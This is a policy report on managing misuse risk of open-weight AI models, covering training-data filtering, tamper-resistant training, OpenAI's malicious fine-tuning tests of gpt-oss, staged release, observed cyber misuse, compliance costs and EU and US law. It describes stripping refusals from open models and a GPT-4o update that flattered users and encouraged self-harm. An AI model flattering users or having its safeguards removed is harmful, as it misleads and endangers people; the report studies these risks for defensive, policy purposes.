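Open-weight developers can reduce misuse risk before release, but no method yet available replaces monitoring how people use a model and withdrawing it if necessary. Part of the mismatch with NIST's drafts came from wording, as with the objective on theft. The monitoring problem comes from open release itself, and rewording the guidance would not let developers see how people use a model on their own computers.

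An open developer has to do most of its work to prevent misuse before it publishes the weights. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to resist changes, test a version deliberately made more dangerous, and release in stages. The evidence is strongest for filtering out specialised biological knowledge. It is much weaker for measures against cyberattacks, where British officials are already reporting misuse.

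### What remains in a downloaded model

Model weights do not include the filters and account checks that a closed developer runs on its servers, or the software that adds a hidden watermark to text and images as a service generates them. Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have published companion models that screen requests and answers. These are useful to an honest company building an app, but someone who wants to misuse the main model can leave the companion switched off.

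A downloaded model keeps its trained behaviour, including its refusals, and any gaps in its knowledge. Refusals are the weaker protection. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, and stripped the refusals from every one while preserving most of its abilities. People can also weaken refusals by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can erode a model's safety training, so a hospital or school that adapts a model may make it less safe without noticing. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models.

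Two OpenAI releases show that publishing a model's weights is irreversible. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. Because a developer can publish weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are public, one that is unsure about a model's dangers loses less by waiting than by publishing too soon.

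Licences do little to manage misuse risk. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, cites allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models even though the licence prohibited it.

### Filtering the training data

Unlike refusal training, which teaches a model to withhold harmful information it has learned, filtering the training data aims to keep the model from learning that information, so that removing the refusals reveals much less.

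O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch. They came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK's AISI. Their filter worked in two steps:

1. Software searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look.
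2. A small language model read the remaining documents and removed those it judged dangerous, while keeping ordinary biology.

In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second step and dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. The two-step filter used less than 1% of the computing power used for training. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 high-end processors.

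O'Brien and colleagues then tested what the models had failed to learn, using a public set of multiple-choice biology questions that stands in for weapons knowledge but is itself fairly harmless. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original set, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a harder version, they scored each answer separately so that the model could not compare them, and the filtered models did about as well as chance. Filtering did not noticeably worsen the models' results on unrelated subjects.

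The filtered models also showed substantial resistance when the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, even after 10,000 training steps (each a small adjustment of the weights) on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. That was more than ten times what the best defences applied after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid the main alternative defence in the study.

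Ten thousand steps is less of an obstacle than it sounds. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost, and Casper and colleagues suggest that computing might cost only tens of dollars. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to obtain suitable text. The public question set and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would presumably require rarer expertise, but nobody has established how much of that material an attacker would need.

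Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer, the models could find it. An additional defence helped, but no combination of defences they tried withstood every attack. They add that if a model can get the information from a search engine, a person can too, so the model may contribute little in such cases.

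The models in the study were also small and had not been trained as chatbots. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and larger models may learn more from whatever data the filters miss.

OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company filtered out hazardous biosecurity text and roughly halved several other biology datasets. To test the effect of this reduction, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not reduced this way. The two performed similarly on biology. Halving a dataset is a much milder step than removing every suspicious document, which may explain why the result differed from that of *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues conclude that results may depend heavily on how a developer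 filters, and complain that developers seldom publish enough detail to compare methods.

"Filtering" can mean several things. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an American open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, released in November. The company filtered personal data and sexual content from its training text and removed duplicates. It did not remove weapons knowledge the way O'Brien and colleagues did, so describing Beam only as "filtered for safety" could mislead readers. The company says that future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms.

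Filtering also does not suit every danger. Casper and colleagues find that it works best on whole technical fields and poorly on general tendencies, such as producing abusive text, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere. They leave open whether it can work where harmful and useful skills overlap, as in cybersecurity. A model that has never learned how attackers exploit software flaws would probably also be worse at finding and fixing those flaws, so developers of coding models have a strong commercial reason not to filter.

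More recent work tries to make filtering more precise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concerns removing individual tokens rather than whole documents, since a harmless document may contain a few unwanted passages. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that filtering suppressed unwanted knowledge more strongly in larger models, in experiments on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. That trend is promising for large developers, but the largest model tested was smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*.

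Labelling is another difficulty, because a filter can only remove text that has been recognised as dangerous. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes steering dangerous knowledge during training into a designated part of the model, which the developer can then remove. This approach tolerates labelling errors better than filtering does. *DETER* (2026) explores whether developers can use the text they would otherwise discard to make it harder to teach a model dangerous subjects later.

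Some developers of specialised biology models already filter their training data. The protein study notes that the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The developers of ESM3-open excluded a large set of viral proteins.

### Training a model to resist changes

Developers can also try to make safety training harder to undo. Unlearning methods suppress dangerous knowledge that the model has already learned. Other methods simulate likely attacks during training so that the model learns to withstand them.

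*A Few Steps Further* (2026) counts such a defence as successful if the altered model still refuses, becomes incoherent or loses its general ability. These defences tend to erode with continued training. Their inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps or examples, but Casper and colleagues found that the same kinds of defence withstood several hundred steps at best when other researchers attacked them. The defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

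This gap is a reason to distrust a developer's test of its own defence. Researchers who design a method know which attacks it handles well, and may not try others. Casper and colleagues expect that enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so they treat tamper resistance as a way to make attacks harder. Their optimism about filtering warrants some caution, since Casper and O'Brien also led the filtering study *Deep Ignorance*.

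Another proposal achieves more resistance by giving up some openness. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) assumes that the provider protects a small but important part of the model, for example by encrypting it, while users can train the rest. Its tests exclude attackers who bypass or replace the protected part. That exclusion may be reasonable for a partly open product, but an ordinary open-weight release gives users unprotected access to every parameter.

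### Testing a deliberately worsened model

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI made harmful versions of it and tested those, to find out what attackers could do with the weights.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and at least $1 million for computing, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they made a version of the model that almost never refused requests, then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

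In biology, the worsened gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and below it on the others. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran separate tests and found that the worsened model performed about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than a DeepSeek model with web access.

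The extra training helped less in cybersecurity. The model with the extra training scored below o3 on practice hacking problems, and neither could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level problem to solve 75% of them. An attacker might accept that many failures when working privately, but probably not when trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

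OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that even the worsened model stayed below "High". The group's conclusion contributed to the decision to publish.

In its comparison, OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so it probably underestimated them and overstated how much gpt-oss added. It may also have underestimated how dangerous gpt-oss could become, because it used fairly small datasets and simple tools and did not test the effect of teaching the model the filtered material. A determined attacker might do better than OpenAI's staff did, especially with tools that appear later. Wallace and colleagues also warn against looking only at marginal risk, because small advances add up.

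The cyber results for gpt-oss are now out of date. Less than a year after that model's release, Kimi K3 completed an entire simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. The tests were different, so the scores are not comparable, but an open-weight developer can no longer assume that its model is unable to complete such an attack.

Tse and colleagues consider worst-case tests necessary before open release, and recommend repeating them whenever the training data, the model's tools or the release method changes. They would also set stricter limits on dangerous abilities for open models than for closed ones, because more people can alter an open model and nobody can keep dangerous users out.

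Refusal rates cannot replace such tests. Reflection AI reports that Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures are useful to a company that plans to run Beam as published. Reflection AI also rates Beam's marginal risk, compared with similar open-weight models, as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

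### Releasing in stages

A developer that is uncertain about its tests can give access to a few people first. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Vetted security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings. The company then widened access and offered an API, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, build this approach into a system of three zones:

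- **Green:** the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if someone modifies the model, so the developer publishes the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with further measures, so the developer releases in stages or restricts access, for example to approved researchers.
- **Red:** the model crosses a limit on dangerous ability, so the developer suspends the release.

Staged release gives developers more choices than publishing or withholding a model, but the stages before publication only provide information and time. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits. Its staged release may have given software companies time to prepare, but it did not remove the model's ability to do this.

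Casper and colleagues examine technical ways to make the middle stages last longer. A developer could split a model between the user's computer and a server, but the constant communication would slow it down and an attacker might reconstruct the missing part. The developer could also lock the model to approved hardware, which many users don't have. A third option is encryption that lets a computer run a model without revealing it, but this currently works only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and the largest open models have trillions. A model under any of these restrictions is not open-weight in the ordinary sense.

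### What researchers have yet to solve

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems, which follow the life of a model from its training data to its use by strangers.

| Stage | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Training data | Why filtering works for some harms and not others; how to filter many languages, images and very large datasets; whether dangerous abilities can arise from harmless data |
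| Training | How to make unlearning last; how to teach a model false beliefs about dangerous procedures without side effects; how to stop it from using harmful information that it looks up |
| Testing | How to build reliable shared tests; which modifications represent the worst case; how to choose attacks and defences to test; how to evaluate thousands of models |
| Staged release | How to keep the private part of a split model secure; how to make split models fast and affordable; whether hardware locks or encryption are practical |
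| Tracing models | How to make watermarks survive modification; how to work out which model another came from; how to prove how a developer trained a model |

The problems in the last row matter because NIST's first draft told open developers to consider other ways of detecting misuse but didn't name any. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for abuse of similar closed models, checking modified versions on public hosting sites, and sharing warnings and incident reports across the industry. They accept that none of these measures would show a developer what people do with private copies. A watermark would help investigators identify a model only if it survived the changes that users routinely make, and current watermarks often don't.

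Developers had reported little work on most of these problems by October 2025. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most-downloaded model families released that year. Six reports mentioned some form of safety-related data selection. Only OpenAI had published tests of a deliberately altered model, and none of the reports mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or ways to trace the model. Some developers may have done more than they reported. There are also signs of change. Z.AI's report on GLM-4.5 mentioned none of these measures, but a year later the company staged the release of GLM-5.3.

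### Misuse of open and closed models

Open-weight models have already caused serious harm. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also count thousands of text models that people have altered specifically to disable safeguards. An altered model is not proof of a crime, since some people simply dislike refusals.

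In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a significant rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Attackers were using software that automates break-ins, which security professionals had originally developed to test their own defences. The attackers paired this software with either cheap, efficient open models or other models accessed through illegal resellers, according to *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, a news report in Brazil's Folha de Pernambuco. Some attacks broke into organisations' systems or disrupted their services.

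The attackers were exploiting familiar kinds of weakness. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* explains that the tools search for systems exposed to the internet and try lists of easily guessed passwords, among other simple methods. Weaknesses that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found within minutes. A developer's worst-case tests could easily miss this danger because they measure advanced abilities, while these attacks depend mostly on speed and low cost. The NCSC says basic security has become more important, but that remedy is largely outside developers' control.

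A closed model's protections can fail too. When a reseller provides access, the developer may not know who is using its service. People also find ways to get around closed models' refusals, and Tse and colleagues note that customers can override safety training through some developers' fine-tuning services. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filters on requests can stop every attack, although the filters can make successful attacks much rarer. But when a closed developer discovers the problem, it can still cut off the reseller or repair the filter.

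The available evidence does not show whether criminals misuse open or closed models more. The NCSC named both routes, but the reports of its findings give no figures for either. Closed developers publish analyses of criminals and state-linked groups on their services, and Bengio and colleagues cite these as evidence that attackers use AI in real operations. Open developers cannot produce comparable records for downloaded models. A count of known cases could therefore make closed models look worse because their developers can see more of the misuse. Bengio and colleagues also found little systematic data on how often criminals use AI to generate material for scams, blackmail and similar offences, or how much harm this does.

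### Benefits to defenders and researchers

Open weights help defenders for some of the same reasons they help attackers. A security team can adapt a model to its own systems and keep using it during an emergency, such as the July attack on Hugging Face. Tse and colleagues argue that open release can make society more resilient in this way, but only if defenders put new models to use faster than attackers do. A large company with its own security staff can probably do this more easily than a small hospital, which may take months to fix a known weakness.

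Researchers benefit more clearly from open weights. Some work on how models reason requires direct access to them, which an API does not provide. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek-R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. But they criticise some large open-weight developers for licence terms or technical obstacles that discourage outside safety tests.

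Research on safeguards depends on openness. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could compare them and look for ways to break the defence. They did not release the text they had filtered out.

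## What does compliance cost universities, non-profits and small companies?

One itemised estimate puts the cost of thorough safety tests and documents at roughly €800,000 to €1.4 million per model. A company like Amazon could easily afford that, but the lower figure is about a third of what it would cost to rent the computers that trained AI2's Olmo 3. Few small developers currently have to spend that much, because most of their models are below the size at which laws require the most expensive work. University and volunteer projects have relied on cheaper tests.

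### Burdens of size and burdens of openness

Small developers pay more in proportion to their budgets because some safety work costs about the same for everyone. Suppose a fixed set of evaluations costs $1 million. That is 0.1% of a $1 billion training budget but 20% of a $5 million one. The percentages are the same whether the developer publishes the weights or keeps them private.

Open release changes the work itself, and sometimes makes it easier.

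| Part of the work | Difficulty for a small developer | Effect of open release |
|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment | Few staff know about weapons or cyberattacks | Must cover modified copies that people may keep for years |
| Capability tests | Computing and staff time | Outsiders can run their own tests without asking for access |
| Expert red teams | Fees, and competition for scarce testers | Testers should also try to retrain the model, and their results must hold for longer |
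| Security | Staff and equipment | Matters mainly until the weights are public |
| Documentation | Staff time | Often easier, because the developer already publishes much of the information |
| Incident handling | Someone must be available at short notice | The developer has no record of private use and relies on reports from others |
| Legal advice | Fees | Exemptions may depend on the licence, and a project may have no single owner |

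Costs that grow with the size of the model are easier on small developers than fixed costs. One example is filtering the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, because a small training run needs little filtering.

### What each part of the work costs

The most detailed prices come from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which a non-profit wrote while lawmakers were still negotiating the EU's AI Act. It priced a European Parliament draft that put heavier duties on general-purpose models than the other proposals then under discussion. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, it estimated:

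- **Internal tests:** €362,500, for two red-teamers and three operations and legal staff working for three months
- **External tests:** €101,162
- **Documentation and quality management:** €360,000, most of it to set up formal procedures for checking the developer's own work

These costs add up to about €824,000, or 1.34% of the estimated investment in the model. For a model trained with a hundred times as much computing, they rise to only €1.41 million, or 0.07% of the investment. The Future Society called the costs negligible and recommended stricter rules.

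That conclusion is reasonable for large companies, but the percentages don't apply to a university or non-profit. The analysis put the investment behind a 10^24 model at €60.7 million. Of this, €41.4 million was for staff, based on half of OpenAI's 2022 wage bill, and most of the rest was for buying chips and other hardware.

AI2 trained a model of about that size for much less. According to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. A common rule of thumb (six operations per parameter for each token of training text) puts the run at about 1.1 × 10^24 operations. The $2.75 million excludes salaries for a team with more than 60 named authors, so the compliance bill would be well under a third of AI2's full costs, though still far more than 1.34%.

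The cost might also be lower in Europe. The Future Society based its estimate on San Francisco salaries, which it said were usually two to three times as high as European ones. At European rates, the internal tests would cost roughly €120,000 to €180,000.

The estimate does not list separate costs for threat assessment, security or incident handling. It partly covers legal work under the internal team, whose three operations and legal staff account for €150,000.

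The price of capability tests varies widely. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that a public leaderboard for AI agents spent $40,000 on 21,730 test attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks. An independent repeat cost $46,000 for 242 runs, an average of about $190 each. Some single runs cost more than $1,000.

Tests of dangerous abilities can be much more expensive. To check whether a model can exploit unpublished software flaws, testers may have to buy such flaws from people who trade in them. An evaluator says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that one flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, partly because the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices.

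A university is unlikely to need that test if its model fails easier ones, and NIST's first draft allowed developers to stop at cheap tests when the results were reassuring. Costs also fall for developers that trail the frontier. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of performance falls by a factor of nine to 900 each year. Even at the low end of that wide range, testing abilities that were new a few years ago would soon be cheap.

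Expert red teams are harder to get. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in its pilot risk assessments. These companies have also given it free access to models. METR could download Olmo 3 without asking AI2, but it would still need staff to test the model, and stronger models would probably take priority.

Axios reports that some evaluators also want outside tests during training instead of just before release. Several rounds of testing would cost more than one, but the case for them is weaker when a model is far behind those already in use.

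Releasing a model openly adds the cost of testing modified versions. Removing a model's refusals is cheap, so even a small laboratory can check what its model does without them. Imitating a capable attacker costs much more. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a $1 million computing budget, which is more than a third of the estimated cost of training Olmo 3. A smaller model would cost less to retrain, but its developer would still need people who know how to make it more dangerous.

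Developers need someone available to handle incidents. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models sets reporting deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. A research group whose members leave when their grants end may struggle to meet a two-day deadline years after a release. The code doesn't estimate the cost of this kind of risk management, and says only that it "merits significant investment of time and resources".

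The same article cites a 2024 estimate from Germany's Federal Statistical Office that complying with the AI Act would cost roughly $600,000 at first and $100,000 a year afterwards for a "high-risk" system, such as one used in law enforcement or critical infrastructure. The estimate is relevant to a start-up that builds such a product on an open model, but not to a laboratory that only publishes weights.

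### Which small developers the rules reach

NIST's drafts apply only to models with at least tens of billions of parameters. Olmo 3, with 32 billion, and the Swiss universities' Apertus, with 70 billion, are large enough, though their developers could reasonably argue that neither is dangerous enough to be covered. Aurora-M, a volunteer-built model with 15 billion, is probably too small.

Under European law, a general-purpose model's duties depend mainly on its training compute. They begin at around 10^23 operations, and the most expensive ones, including safety tests and incident reports, begin at 10^25. Olmo 3 and Apertus fall between the two thresholds. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training a model at the upper threshold at tens of millions of euros and said that only a handful of companies made models that reached it. There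 were 25 models above that threshold by February 2025, according to Epoch AI figures cited in Osborne's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025).

A US proposal from September 2024 would have covered even fewer developers. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* describes a proposed requirement to file quarterly reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

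These thresholds address much of the complaint about cost. Usually only developers that can spend tens of millions on training have to run the tests, and they can usually find another million to do so. By The Future Society's figures, the companies with the largest models also spend the smallest share of their investment on compliance.

But at least one university project is close to the European threshold. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Apertus* that training the larger version of their model took 6.74 × 10^24 operations. A training run 50% larger would cross the threshold, and the Swiss institutions behind the model plan more capable versions.

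Crossing the threshold would be weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Apertus used about six times as much compute as my rule-of-thumb estimate for Olmo 3, yet Ettinger and colleagues found that it scored 0.3% on a 2024 mathematics contest, compared with 80.6% for Olmo 3.1. Much of the difference is because AI2 had trained Olmo to reason step by step. A compute threshold can still place heavier duties on the developer of the weaker model.

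Developers may also need legal advice to find out whether they are exempt. The AI Act does not apply to models made solely for scientific research, but *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) explains that the line between commercial and non-commercial activity is unclear and that non-profits can fall on either side of it. Apertus comes from universities, but its licence allows commercial use and the telecommunications company Swisscom helps fund it.

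Ownership can be unclear too. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) argued that the American reporting plan could burden open-source projects disproportionately because they don't fit traditional models of ownership and possession. Aurora-M, for example, had contributors from more than 30 institutions, so it would not be obvious who should file a report. But Aurora-M would have been far below the proposed reporting threshold.

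### How Apertus, Olmo and Aurora-M coped

The Apertus team had far more computing power than most universities. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre contributed more than 10 million processor-hours to Apertus and related research, according to *Apertus*, a page from the Lausanne institute EPFL. The main training run took about 6 million of those hours, which would cost around $12 million at the rate AI2 used for a different chip. But a team presumably cannot use time on a public supercomputer to hire a red team or a lawyer, so its training budget may be a poor guide to what it can spend on compliance.

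Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested safety mostly with public benchmarks, which they adapted to save work. They cut one set of prompts to a tenth of its size and scored the answers with an open model they could run themselves. They also manually tested requests for help with chemical, biological and other weapons, medical disinformation, and propaganda in less common languages. They found room for improvement but nothing that justified delaying the release, and they set up a public page where users could report problems.

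These tests fell short of the independent, well-resourced red team that NIST's first draft recommended. Hernández-Cano and colleagues did the manual testing themselves. They acknowledge that their main multilingual safety benchmark covered 12 languages, although they had trained the model to converse in 149. They also decided not to make the model resist jailbreaks, because anyone with the weights can remove its refusals. They left this protection to the companies that deploy the model.

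That decision makes the contents of the training data more important. The team filtered out personal information, toxic text and pages whose owners had objected to AI training. Unlike the filter O'Brien and colleagues built, these did not target weapons knowledge.

Small developers used cheap methods, but their models were not clearly worse than those of large companies at refusing harmful requests. HarmBench tests how often models comply with such requests, so lower scores are better. The larger Apertus model scored 31.9% and AI2's OLMo 2, at 32 billion parameters, scored 22.5%, while Google's Gemma 3, at 27 billion, scored 49.4%. These results cover only trained refusals.

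AI2 tested the safety of Olmo 3 with public benchmarks and an automatic classifier called WildGuard. Because the training data is public, other researchers can investigate where a harmful answer came from. Publishing the data doesn't cover the cost of an expert red team, but it lets outsiders do some of the safety work.

The volunteers behind Aurora-M tried to address the concerns in President Biden's 2023 executive order directly. They assembled 5,000 instructions and suitable responses on subjects such as cyberattacks, weapons and privacy (Nakamura, Mishra and colleagues, 2024, *Aurora-M*). They drew on existing data about harmless answers, generated other examples from templates, reviewed and edited the responses, and then fine-tuned the model on the collection.

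Four volunteers scored the answers of the original and fine-tuned models. A harmful answer got −2 points, a harmless but unhelpful one got 1, and a harmless and helpful one got 2. The fine-tuned model scored much higher. Its answers also became safer in languages that the team had not focused on, such as German, even though most of the safety examples were in English.

The AI Alliance cited Aurora-M in its comments to NIST as an example of work that helps assess misuse. Aurora-M shows that a volunteer project can improve a model's ordinary behaviour at little expense. But its scores apply only to the model as published, and four volunteers cannot replace specialists in biological weapons.

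### Documentation as an advantage for open developers

Small open developers were among the first to meet a European requirement to publish a summary of the data used to train a model. By March 2026 only four providers had published one, all for small or open-source models, according to ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026). Blankvoort and Pandit (2026), who developed a way to grade the summaries, found that no major provider had published one at the time of writing.

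The early summaries were also fairly good. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reports that the researchers reviewed five and only the one for Microsoft's Phi failed. Those for Apertus and Hugging Face's SmolLM passed.

More companies published summaries as enforcement approached. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the average grade in August was C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The Swiss team published its summary for Apertus 1.5 three days after releasing the model, and AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gave the summary a C and a C+. The summary got full marks for its account of public datasets, but almost none for scraped web pages, because it mentioned crawlers without describing them.

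Cost can hardly explain why Google or OpenAI took longer than a university. A developer that already publishes its training data has less to prepare and fewer secrets to protect, while a company facing copyright lawsuits may have reasons to disclose as little as possible. Many open-weight companies lack this advantage because they are not open about their data. The lab found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax.

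### Start-ups and researchers that use open models

Guidance for initial developers can also affect people who never train a large model. A start-up that builds an app on a closed API usually gets filters for harmful requests and answers as part of the service. If it uses downloaded weights instead, it has to find, connect and update filters itself.

François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, describe this problem in the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024. More than 45 specialists took part. They reported three obstacles for people who build with open models:

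- Safety tools lack common standards, so they overlap and often don't work together, which adds to development time and cost.
- New uses and risks appear faster than builders can update their safeguards.
- Laws on AI, copyright and child sexual abuse material can require builders to control what goes into and comes out of their systems.

The first obstacle is clearly worse for users of open models, but the second affects closed models too. François and colleagues give the example of medical transcription tools that inserted racist remarks, violent language and imaginary treatments into patients' records. A provider's standard filter might catch the violent language, but probably not a plausible treatment that no doctor had prescribed. The start-up would have to test for that whether its model was open or closed.

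The proceedings give no prices for this work, and many of the participants came from organisations that develop or promote open models. The proceedings also describe the extra responsibility as partly a benefit, because a builder that controls its own safety tools is not exposed to unexpected changes by a provider. Some small users choose open weights for similar reasons. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* reports that the Swiss canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a commercial provider, and that the Basel news site Bajour runs it locally to prepare a daily newsletter.

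Researchers and start-ups would lose more if developers stopped publishing weights. The Aurora-M volunteers built their model by taking StarCoderPlus, an existing open model, and training it further on 128 processors for 48 days. Medical researchers at EPFL have also used Apertus as one of the foundations for their own models. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the leading open research on one method of training models to reason had relied on weights from developers that did not disclose their training data. Those researchers would have preferred more information, but they could not have done the same work through an ordinary API.

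### Have compliance costs stopped releases?

The AI Alliance warned NIST that restrictive guidance could deter responsible developers while less careful ones continued their work. It also expected conflicting rules in different countries to hurt small companies most, since they cannot afford to comply with each set separately, and investors may avoid them while the rules are uncertain.

This is plausible, but there is no evidence that compliance costs have deterred releases. The AI Alliance named no developer that had withheld weights because of guidance or law. Its comments also concerned draft voluntary guidance, not a law.

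The growing number of open models doesn't show whether compliance costs are stopping smaller developers. Amazon and Moonshot can afford costs that would stop a university, and a laboratory that abandons a release has little reason to announce it. Researchers could get better evidence by asking small developers which releases they cancelled, delayed or reduced in size, and why. They could also check whether training runs cluster just below 10^25 operations, which would suggest that developers are limiting their models to avoid the heavier European duties, although a team may also stop there because it has run out of money or computing time.

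## How do EU law and US state laws treat open release?

The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its paperwork, unless they are among the most capable. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act neither reduce nor add duties for open release. They cover only developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most of their duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. None of the three laws bans publishing weights outright. Under the EU act, however, a provider of a highly capable model may have to withdraw or recall it, which is the hardest duty for an open developer to perform.

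### What the AI Act requires of each provider

Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. The European Commission (2025) explained these terms in guidelines published two weeks before the duties began on 2 August 2025. A developer anywhere in the world places a model on the EU market by uploading it to a site where Europeans can download it. The developer, not the hosting site, is then the provider. If a consortium develops the model, the consortium's coordinator is usually the provider, which provisionally answers who is responsible in volunteer projects such as Aurora-M.

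A developer can avoid these duties by clearly excluding the EU in its distribution terms. A company that builds the model into a European product then becomes the provider and may have to document a model it did not train.

The table shows the main duties. The first four come from the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which gives the text as amended to July 2026.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
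|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain security | No | No | Yes |

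The exemption assumes that an open release already provides much of the transparency the documentation is meant to provide. Anyone can inspect the weights, and the developer must also publish information about the model's architecture and use. But the weights reveal little about the training data or how the developer handled copyright, so the duties on those two subjects remain.

The same reasoning explains why the exemption ends for systemic-risk models, since publishing a model does not test it for dangerous abilities. Recital 112 of the Act says early notification is especially valuable for planned open releases, because compliance measures may be harder to apply after release. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that open-source providers must also notify the Commission.

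The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk, but a provider can contest this. If a future Apertus crossed the threshold, the Swiss institutions could argue that it was far less capable than the leading models. They would still have to notify the Commission within two weeks and prepare the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

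### Which licences and business models qualify

To qualify as open source under the EU AI Act, a model needs a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. The developer doesn't have to publish the training data or training code. The Act's category is therefore closer to the G7's "Open Weights AI" than to its "Open Source AI".

The Commission's guidelines allow a licence to require credit for the original developer, or to require that modified versions carry similar terms. They rule out licences that:

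- limit use to research or non-commercial purposes
- forbid redistribution
- require a further licence once a user passes a certain size
- require separate commercial licences for particular uses

As an exception, EU law allows a licence to restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and doesn't unfairly target particular users. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source software forbids restrictions on fields of use, so a licence that bans weapons development could qualify under EU law but not under that definition.

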